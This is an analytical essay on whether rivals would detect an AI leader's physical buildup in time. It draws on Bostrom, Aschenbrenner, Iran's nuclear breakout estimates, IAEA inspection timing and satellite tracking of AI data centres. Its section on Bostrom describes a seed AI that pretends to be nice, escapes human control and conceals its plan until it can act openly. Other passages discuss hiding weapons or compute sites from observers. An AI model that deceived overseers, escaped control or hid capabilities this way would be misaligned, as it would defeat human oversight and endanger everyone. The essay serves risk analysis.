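# Would a physical buildup by the leader in AI be seen in time? Observability, warning time and response

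## The claim that a physical buildup would give warning

Artificial intelligence may one day give a single state, company or AI system a large advantage in cognitive work such as research, writing software, planning campaigns and designing machines. Many people who write about that prospect expect that the leader would still have to build what it designed before it could win a war, which would take factories, electricity, metals, machine tools and time. Much of that work happens outdoors or depends on orders from other companies, so they expect that rivals would notice the buildup while it was under way and could copy, sabotage or attack it before the leader had finished.

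A lot of policy depends on whether a physical buildup would give warning. If it would, governments can wait to respond until after a leap in machine intelligence, because the leader would still have to build physical infrastructure to use it. If not, they have to act on the AI itself, before any construction begins.

### From a lead in thinking to a decisive advantage

A cognitive lead is an advantage in the quality, speed or quantity of machine thinking. It is usually measured by how many months or years the nearest rival would need to catch up. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what such a lead might turn into, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world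 domination". Whoever had this advantage could form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single decision-making agency at the global level.

In his account, the outcome depends on how far apart the leading projects are, and that depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, his term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his example, each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start finishes in month twelve, three months before its rival reaches the self-improving stage. Its modest head start has become a very large lead, at least in thinking ability. Whether the leader can do anything with those three months is a separate question.

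In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too loose to test against particular scenarios. He counts an advantage as decisive if its holder could, alone, stop every other actor from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. This is a lower bar than ruling the world, and the holder might need to build far less equipment to cripple a few rival programmes than to occupy their countries.

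The willingness clause has some historical support. Pimpale points to the late 1940s and early 1950s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Both sides knew this advantage would not last long, and some American hawks argued for a preventive war. No president ordered one. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, built bombs and the aircraft and missiles to carry them, eroding a lead that the United States had already turned into military force.

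### Bostrom's two phases and Aschenbrenner's factories

In Bostrom's best-known scenario, an AI acts on its own. Grace's notes on the following chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, describe the sequence. Researchers make a "seed AI", which becomes the main force behind its own improvement. In a covert phase, the AI then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes human control. In the overt phase it carries out the plan, perhaps killing the humans at the start to remove opposition.

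The AI moves from the covert phase to the overt one once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, so people who learn of the plan from its execution learn of it too late. Bostrom describes solar panels and nuclear reactors covering the Earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks, but in his story this construction comes after the AI has won. He thinks a single compliant human accomplice would probably be enough to do the physical work the AI needs during the covert phase, so an analyst searching satellite images for giant factories would be looking for the wrong thing.

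Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a much more industrial buildup. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he responded by founding an investment fund and publishing a 165-page series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. In the instalment *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects automated AI researchers to solve robotics, which he considers mainly a problem of algorithms rather than hardware. In his account, people run the factories at first, then AI systems direct human workers, and finally robots do everything. He imagines robot factories building more robot factories and quickly covering the Nevada desert.

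Aschenbrenner writes of that industry producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, with factories able to make thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent owns. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, and he expects armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". He adds that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down.

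His historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The war also shows that ample warning may not prevent defeat. The coalition shipped its forces to the Gulf in plain view from August 1990 to January 1991, and Iraq's army was beaten even though it spent those months digging in.

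### The argument in five premises

The expectation that a buildup would give rivals time to respond is really several claims stacked together:

1. A large buildup gives off signatures, meaning traces that an outsider can measure, such as heat, power draw, construction, purchases or price changes.
2. Outsiders detect those signatures well before the builder finishes.
3. They read the evidence correctly and believe it.
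4. They act in the time left, and what they do has a real effect.
5. No other route to decisive force skips the large buildup.

If all five hold, the leader loses much of its advantage before it can turn that advantage into military force. The leader could still end up richer and better armed than anyone else. Rivals don't have to stop the buildup altogether, only to catch up or slow it enough that nobody reaches the decisive point unopposed.

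The first four premises form a chain, because outsiders cannot believe evidence they never collected or act on a threat they do not believe in. The fifth, that no route skips the buildup, is independent of them, but if it fails the other four hardly matter, because the leader could take a route that observers are not watching. The full argument can be doubtful even when each premise looks likely. Someone who gives each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the full argument at about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it falls to about 33 percent.

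How much detection matters also depends on the kind of weapon. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which their owner can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which lose their value once others know of them. Nuclear weapons are a public capability, and the threat alone may make others back down. His example of a covert capability is a drone swarm that an AI laboratory hides from the state. Discovering the swarm may be enough to defeat the laboratory. But a state that builds millions of interceptors may not care whether its rivals see them, and the rivals would then need a way to counter the buildup as well as detect it.

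### Who would be watching

Five kinds of observer could pick up a buildup, and they collect very different things.

| Observer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Satellites | Earthworks, new buildings, power lines and traffic in photographs; waste heat in infrared; large structures through cloud and darkness by radar |
| Intercepted signals | Conversations among managers, officers and suppliers; radio data from weapons tests |
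| Human sources | Plans, purposes and internal disagreements, from employees, defectors and recruited agents |
| Public records | Building permits, applications for grid connections, company accounts, customs data, job advertisements |
| Markets | Rising prices, shortages and longer delivery times for chips, turbines, metals or machine tools |

Satellites, public records and markets are good at showing that somebody is building something large, but much weaker at showing what it is for. A plant that makes delivery drones and a plant that makes armed ones can have the same roof and use as much electricity. Intercepted conversations and human sources are best at revealing purpose, but they are also the sources most exposed to automation. Grace lists AI solutions to the problem of loyalty among the things that could widen a leader's gap. Bostrom reasons that an AI has no disgruntled employees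 for a competitor to poach or bribe. A factory run entirely by robots would still give off detectable heat, but it would have no workers who might develop doubts and reveal what it was making.

### Who relies on the argument

Few authors set out all five premises. Most lean on one or two of them and take the rest for granted.

The best-supported idea is that force needs industry. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that once machine intelligence is abundant, laboratories, production lines, test ranges and networks for gathering combat data become the scarce inputs, because an AI that drafts plans at great speed cannot by itself assemble parts or measure conditions in the world. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose review of Bostrom's book appears in *Superintelligence 8*, questions a more basic assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching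 gain in power. Bostrom attributes humanity's rise to a small increase in brain size, but Davis answers that the much larger increases before it had no such effect.

In a guest passage in Grace's notes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also doubts that a small group with a technical edge could outcompete everybody else. Such a group still does less research than the rest of the world combined, so he thinks a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. In the comments he adds that a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that others would more probably confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than let it steal theirs. That last point assumes that others would notice in time and be willing to act. Christiano grants that a rapid and unexpected jump in ability could change his conclusion, though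 he thinks one unlikely.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also rely on detection and response, but at an earlier stage. They propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals meet any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Rivals would watch the AI project itself and sabotage it before any weapons factory exists. This removes the need for the fifth premise, since a disabled AI project can neither build drones nor take a short cut to force. But rivals would have to act when they can point only to computers and intentions. Aschenbrenner foresees the same temptation, writing in a footnote that states will have a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before their owners gain "a sufficient physical advantage".

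*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post about weaker countries' options, suggests that American allies could secure access to advanced AI by keeping the ability to destroy US data centres if Washington cut them off. It also advises them to build factories, robots and chip plants and to maintain nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. Most of these measures prepare for the fourth premise by arranging the response long before the warning arrives.

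### Who doubts it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would not have to start from scratch, because humans have already built computers, industrial machines and laboratories that a superintelligence could take over. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taking over an existing factory would involve no new construction for satellites to photograph. But in the same passage they describe existing robots building new, more efficient robot factories, so a phase of construction would still follow. The dispute is then about how far the AI could get with existing equipment before it had to build in the open. Aschenbrenner concedes something similar about states. He thinks a lead of mere months might be decisive through hacking and limited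 drone swarms, before superintelligence had spread through industry.

People might also see a buildup and not believe it is a threat. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that gathers resources and trust slowly, until people depend on it for infrastructure, security and the economy. By the time it strikes, resistance would be negligible. Its growing power would be visible throughout but would look like ordinary commerce. Pimpale argues, however, that an actor willing to seize a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to take the first one that works, because competitors may catch up while it waits. The slow scenario is therefore more plausible for an AI with no serious rivals.

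Even a visible buildup could move too fast for other countries to respond. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar note that some technologies may not accelerate until industry has expanded, because their experiments need physical infrastructure, and that many routes to an AI takeover also involve new infrastructure. Both points support the claim that a buildup would give warning. But they also expect that if robot industry grows fast enough, the leading country could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Some people think leaked secrets would narrow the gap, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying happen at a human pace and would not speed up to match a country making technical and economic progress at 100 times the normal rate. That figure is hypothetical, and factories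 may never keep up with it. If they did, a rival government that took one month to agree on a response would give the leader time to make more than eight years of progress at the normal rate.

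## Warning time and breakout time

Detecting a buildup is useful only if enough time remains to respond. That depends on whether the builder needs longer to finish than outsiders need to notice, believe the evidence and act. Arms control specialists have estimated and compared these times for nuclear programmes for decades, most publicly for Iran's.

Breakout time is how long a builder needs to reach a defined threshold from its present position once it decides to do so. It depends only on what the builder owns and knows. Warning time is the time between outsiders first having evidence of the move and the builder reaching the threshold, so it also depends on how well outsiders are watching. A country with a breakout time of twelve months gives no warning time if nobody is watching, but may give almost twelve months if inspectors visit its plants every day.

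### The margin formula

Outsiders lose time in three ways. The detection lag is the time from the start of a buildup to the first evidence of it in an outsider's hands. The recognition lag is the time between holding that evidence and believing what it means. An agency can have a photograph of a new factory for months before anyone there concludes that the factory makes weapons. The response lag runs from belief to a countermeasure that works, and it consists of decision time and action time. Whatever remains is the margin:

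margin = build time − (detection lag + recognition lag + decision time + action time)

Build time here is the breakout time, counted from the first day of the buildup. A positive margin means the countermeasure takes effect before the builder finishes, and a negative one means it takes effect that many months too late.

Suppose a buildup takes 36 months, and outsiders need 14 months to detect it, 4 to believe the evidence, 6 to decide and 9 to act. Their response takes 33 months in total, which leaves a margin of 3. If the builder worked twice as fast and the outsiders took just as long, the buildup would be complete after 18 months, 15 months before the outsiders finished responding.

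| Event | 36-month buildup | 18-month buildup |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get their first evidence | Month 14 | Month 14 |
| They believe it | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| They decide what to do | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| The countermeasure works | Month 33 | Month 33 |
| The builder finishes | Month 36 | Month 18 |
| Margin | 3 months | −15 months |

Halving the build time cuts the warning time from 22 months to 4 because the detection lag stays the same. In the faster case, outsiders accept the evidence in the same month that the builder finishes. If the builder and the outsiders both became twice as fast, outsiders would still accept the evidence before the builder finished, but by a smaller margin.

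A faster buildup may also be easier to spot, since more construction happens each month. If outsiders notice once a certain amount has been built, however long that took, the detection lag would also halve, to 7 months. The margin would still be −8 months. To break even, outsiders would have to cut their other delays from 19 months to 11.

The formula assumes the steps happen one after another, but a government can save time by preparing a response while its analysts are still arguing. It also requires four estimates that nobody can make precisely. If each of the four lags in the 36-month example could be off by two months either way, the margin could be anywhere from −5 to 11 months.

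### Why Iran's breakout time fell so far

Iran's programme uses gas centrifuges, which spin a gaseous uranium compound at high speed to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons and most reactors need. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Power-reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can produce the material for both.

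The threshold comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) and 8 kilograms for plutonium. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, called them technically indefensible and wanted those for directly usable material cut to about an eighth. For Iran, US officials usually define the threshold slightly differently, as enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

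Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven of which are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. Getting from 4 to 20 percent means removing another 140, from 20 to 60 percent another 23, and from 60 to 90 percent only about four. This sketch ignores the uranium-235 that ends up in the waste, but Cochran's calculations support the same conclusion. He finds that producing a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes 5,422 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, starting from natural uranium but only 1,769 starting from uranium at 4 percent, so about two thirds of the effort goes into reaching the level of ordinary reactor fuel.

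A country can therefore shorten its breakout time for years by stockpiling enriched uranium, without starting a breakout. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers was designed to address this problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the agreement limited Iran's enrichment capacity and capped its stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67 percent. Under those limits, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough material for one weapon in its declared plants, and they were meant to keep it that way for at least ten years.

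President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors verified that Iran was exceeding its limits. The table lists US government estimates through these changes, taken from that report, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (last updated in 2019), and Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

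| When | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon | A finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Two to three months | Up to one year |
| With the 2015 agreement in force | At least one year | About one year |
| Spring 2022 | As little as one week | About one year for the steps other than making the uranium |
| Just before the strikes of June 2025 | Probably less than one week | Three to six months |
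| After those strikes | Unclear | Nine months to one year |
| After two months of war in 2026 | Unclear | Nine months to one year |

Between the nuclear agreement with Iran and 2025, the estimated time Iran would need to produce enough material for a weapon fell from a year to under a week. The estimated time to build a finished weapon fell much less, from about a year to between three and six months. State Department officials concluded that returning to the agreement's limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Iran would keep that experience even if it shipped its uranium abroad.

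### What the strikes did to the estimates and to the inspectors

In May 2025, the IAEA reported that Iran's stock of uranium close to weapons grade had grown by about half in three months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Ynetnews reported that, after the strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated Iran would need nine months to a year to finish a weapon, about half a year longer than their earlier estimate of three to six months.

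The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and one of President Trump's stated aims was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. He had earlier said that the 2025 strikes "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment facilities, and some members of Congress asked why he needed another campaign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

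Two months into that war, the intelligence estimate had not changed. One reason is that American attacks concentrated on conventional forces and Iran's leadership. Another is that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had its uranium. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of the Iranian programme, told reporters that the material was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. Some experts think the setback is larger than the estimate implies. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argued that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that works.

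The strikes also cut off the inspectors' access. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By November 2026, it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels. It estimates that the highly enriched uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for ten bombs. Director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. His inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September.

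One uninspected enrichment plant makes Iran's breakout time particularly hard to estimate. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing started first (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). The IAEA is increasingly concerned that nobody has inspected it since (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material (The National, 2026, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*).

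The strikes added roughly six months to Iran's build time and an unknown amount to the detection lag. If the lag has grown by more than six months, outsiders now have a smaller margin than before the bombing. US intelligence agencies also monitor Iran, and they may well know more than they publish. Satellite images suggest that Iran has repaired its bombed nuclear sites more slowly than its missile sites. They also show vehicles moving near the Isfahan tunnels, but they don't establish where the uranium is. The State Department has offered a reward of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

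American and Iranian officials have said that Iran did not resume enrichment in 2026, and in a June 2026 memorandum Iran reaffirmed that it would not seek nuclear weapons. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over inspections (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time covers only producing the uranium for a bomb, so a breakout time of one week doesn't mean a country could have a bomb in a week. The country also has to turn the uranium into metal parts, design a working weapon and build the explosive system that sets it off. In April 2022, a State Department official estimated that those steps would take Iran about a year. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months" in March 2023 without explaining his assumptions. A country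 can work on these steps while it enriches uranium, so whichever takes longer determines the total time. In 2022, building the weapon would have taken Iran longer than enriching the uranium.

Watching uranium enrichment still makes sense because many experts consider it the hardest part of a weapons programme, and it is the easiest part for inspectors to measure. Work on a warhead needs less space and is harder for outsiders to see. Once a country has enough weapons-grade uranium, outsiders may not get another clear signal before it has a bomb.

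Breakout time is also counted from a decision that may never be made. In 2025 US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and had not restarted the weapons programme it suspended in 2003, though they also estimated that it could produce the material for one in about a week. The estimate measured Iran's capability, which had changed enormously since the 2015 agreement, rather than its intentions.

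The published estimates for the 2015 agreement also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, which cameras and inspectors would be monitoring. A government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to build a secret plant instead, a route analysts call "sneak-out". According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert plants than declared ones. Better monitoring at known sites makes a careful government less likely to take the route that breakout time describes.

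Centrifuges make sneak-out easier than older enrichment methods did because they use far less power and floor space. Cochran argued that a state could hide a small plant from both inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and that a declared plant would help by providing cover for buying the parts. A secret plant could also start with uranium already enriched at a declared plant, which would leave much less enrichment to do. Outsiders don't have the facts they would need to estimate how long a state with a secret plant would take to produce a bomb's worth of material.

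*IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes how the agency concentrated on declared material until 1991, when it learned of Iraq's undeclared programme. In its annual statement for that year, the agency conceded that states could break their agreements without detection, particularly at undeclared sites. It then won broader rights of access through a model protocol in 1997 and began assessing each country as a whole. Neither the IAEA nor the US government has publicly described evidence that Iran is secretly producing bomb material. While inspectors still had access, officials of both expressed confidence that they could detect a breakout at declared or secret sites.

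Finally, breakout time does not account for how long a response takes. Whether one year is long enough depends on how quickly other governments can agree on a response and carry it out. In 2025, Israel and the United States launched air strikes within weeks of the IAEA's report on the growing stockpile, though both had spent decades on policy towards Iran. Diplomacy was much slower. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. That was about fifteen months after inspectors lost access, longer than the one-year breakout time the 2015 agreement was meant to guarantee.

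### How often inspectors have to look

The IAEA bases the time between its inspections on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into bomb parts. Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium every 60 days, and the state can make bomb parts from it in 20. If the state removes some the morning after a visit, the inspectors may not find out for 59 days, long after the parts are finished. The visits therefore have to be at most 20 days apart.

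The agency defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. As a worst case, it assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, tested its methods and finished every non-nuclear part. Conversion time excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. Cochran quotes the agency's goals from the 2001 edition of its glossary.

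| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months | One year |

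The goals determined how often inspectors visited a site, and the IAEA allowed longer intervals between visits in countries where it had found no sign of undeclared work. In the current edition, the agency still bases the frequency of its checks on the time available for detection, but it plans them country by country.

Cochran accepts the shortest conversion time. He estimates that in 1945, workers at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month goal is therefore puzzling, since a state could finish its parts well before inspectors had to notice. He also argues that even an interval equal to the conversion time would be too long. If inspectors arrive just as the parts are ready, there is almost no warning time, and the agency would need weeks to write its report and take it to the Security Council.

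The timeliness goals cover only the detection lag and leave no time for recognition or response. Cochran concluded that no inspection schedule could fix this for the most dangerous materials, and that countries without nuclear weapons should not possess significant quantities of these materials or run any enrichment plants. His proposal would move the threshold to an earlier stage, when there is still time to react.

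### A threshold for AI-driven force

AI has no agreed equivalent of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale tries to estimate a breakout time for one route. A counterforce strike is an attack on a rival's military forces, in this case on its nuclear weapons before it can fire them. A state that could do this to every nuclear rival and survive any retaliation would have a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to reach this point after achieving "a sufficient AI lead".

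The project would need a great deal of hardware. The attacker would have to find submarines at sea, track mobile missile launchers, hit its targets quickly and shoot down any missiles that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors for missile defence, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 percent. He thinks AI could cut design and production costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. Outsiders could hardly miss a fleet that size, but they might mistake its purpose. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as, for example, a data centre in space.

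It is hard to say when the two to five years begin, because Pimpale does not specify how large a lead would be sufficient. He calls his analysis qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret. He sets it between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that either the United States or China is significantly ahead, with AI that can do most programming and routine office work. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, he uses "breakout time" differently, to mean how long a person or group would have to control a superintelligence to gain the advantage, and he asks whether a rogue employee could do it in a few hours. That period starts when someone takes control of the superintelligence, so it has little to do with the years a country might spend building interceptors.

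The end point can also move, because a first-strike capability depends on both sides, whereas a significant quantity of uranium is 25 kilograms whatever Iran's neighbours do. In peacetime, most of a country's missiles, bombers and mobile launchers sit in known places. If the country is alarmed, it can send the launchers out onto the roads and more submarines to sea, and an attacker who was ready last week may no longer be. The end point also depends on how many retaliatory hits the attacker is willing to accept.

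This gives defenders a cheap and fast response, since dispersing launchers takes far less time than building a missile shield. Pimpale doubts it would be enough for long, because an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. Still, his estimate of two to five years leaves the outcome open, because the 33 months of lags in the earlier example fall within that range.

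A vague threshold weakens each step of the calculation. Analysts cannot tell how far a country is from a threshold they have not defined, so they can disagree for a long time about whether it is close, and the recognition lag grows. Inspectors have no conversion time on which to base their visits. A government can protect itself by setting the threshold early, for instance at the first sign of mass interceptor production, but it will then raise more false alarms about countries that only want to defend themselves. The probability of a false alarm is one of the four numbers behind the IAEA's traditional inspection goals, as Hibbs and colleagues explain. The others are the significant quantity, the detection time and the probability of detection, and all four depend on having something to count.

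The line does not have to be exact. Cochran thinks the IAEA's significant quantities are wrong by a factor of eight, but inspectors have used them for decades because everybody can measure a kilogram. Governments worried about counterforce could agree on a similar rough figure, such as the number of interceptors relative to a rival's missiles. Some other routes may have no such figure. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes cyberweapons on its list, and the only equipment they require is a computer.

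## What large factories and computing sites emit

The argument that a buildup would give warning assumes that large industrial projects leave traces outsiders can measure. AI data centres are a good test of this, because researchers without secret sources already track them from above. A building full of AI chips needs heavy power connections, and because computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, it also needs large cooling equipment. Most operators put both outdoors.

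Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks 96 of these sites. By late November 2026, their computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads brought the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site, Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. One megawatt is roughly what 900 American homes use.

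### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers get from a photograph to a number of chips. They usually hear of a site through news stories, company announcements or social media, though while looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They check for three features that together set an AI data centre apart from a warehouse or an ordinary factory: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they estimate its size:

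1. They identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans, which takes images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its floor area and the number and width of its fans, using a formula fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products.
3. They multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. This gives the IT power, meaning the electricity the computing equipment can draw.
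4. They work out which chips the owner probably installed, then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and a formula based on these counts gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the towers' water flow, which converts to almost exactly the same figure.

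The formula can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where the researchers could compare their results with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of it, although they had tuned the formula on some of the same data. They think 80 percent of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause larger errors. The researchers once treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

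Suppose a company builds a site for 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Assume power supplies and lighting add 10 percent to the heat, and the company buys the same cooling towers as Google in Omaha, which can remove about 30 MW each.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
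|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100,000 × 1.275 kilowatts | 127.5 MW |
| All computing equipment | × 1.14 for networking and other hardware | 145 MW |
| Heat to remove | × 1.1 | 160 MW |
| Cooling towers | ÷ 30 MW each | 5.3, so the company installs six |

An analyst who estimated the number of chips from a count of six cooling towers would get 113,000, which is 13 percent too high. If the cooling estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the result could be anywhere from 80,000 to 158,000 chips, and if it were off by a factor of two, anywhere from 56,000 to 225,000.

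A wrong guess about the chips matters just as much. Researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the newer of two sites that Elon Musk's AI company has built in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents with 946 MW of power. At that ratio, the six towers in the example would be cooling about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and they would look the same.

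The same amount of electricity also supports more computing every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site's computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is 4.5 times the computing on 1.7 times the power. Someone who estimated capacity from the cooling equipment and assumed the chips were unchanged would miss most of the growth.

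### What the images showed that the companies did not

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks, for two sites, how much satellite images add to what companies announce about their own progress.

Khazna Data Centers announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before supports the claim, even though each pixel covers ten metres. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards there, five months before the company announced anything at the site. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework still looked unfinished in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company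 had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

Khazna overstated its progress, which would hardly worry a rival government. The omission in Memphis was more troubling. Musk's company, then called xAI, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site, but by April 2025 photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within the 15 permitted. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines, but the photographs came from a specially commissioned flight, and a government can keep aeroplanes out of its airspace.

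In Memphis the images also gave a rough idea of the power supply. The local utility had published an annotated image that gave a planned substation's capacity as 150 MW. A third substation in a later image looked about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, consistent with the utility's statements. Epoch AI's estimate from cooling was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW.

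Images are most useful while a site is under construction. Before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. Once it is finished, the main visible sign of activity may be the cars in the car park. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, which leaves plenty of time to photograph them. But Berg and Ho point out that xAI put together its Colossus cluster in just over four months, so someone who checked the area every six months could have missed all of the construction.

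### How small a site outsiders can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small an AI site can get before outsiders are unlikely to find it. They use a figure of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | High; difficult to hide even with effort |
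| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

Cooling towers can make a site of 10,000 stand out. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings, so a row of towers next to a small building looks odd. Below 5 to 10 MW, towers are not worth the money, and the building looks like its neighbours. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 if their owners are actively hiding them.

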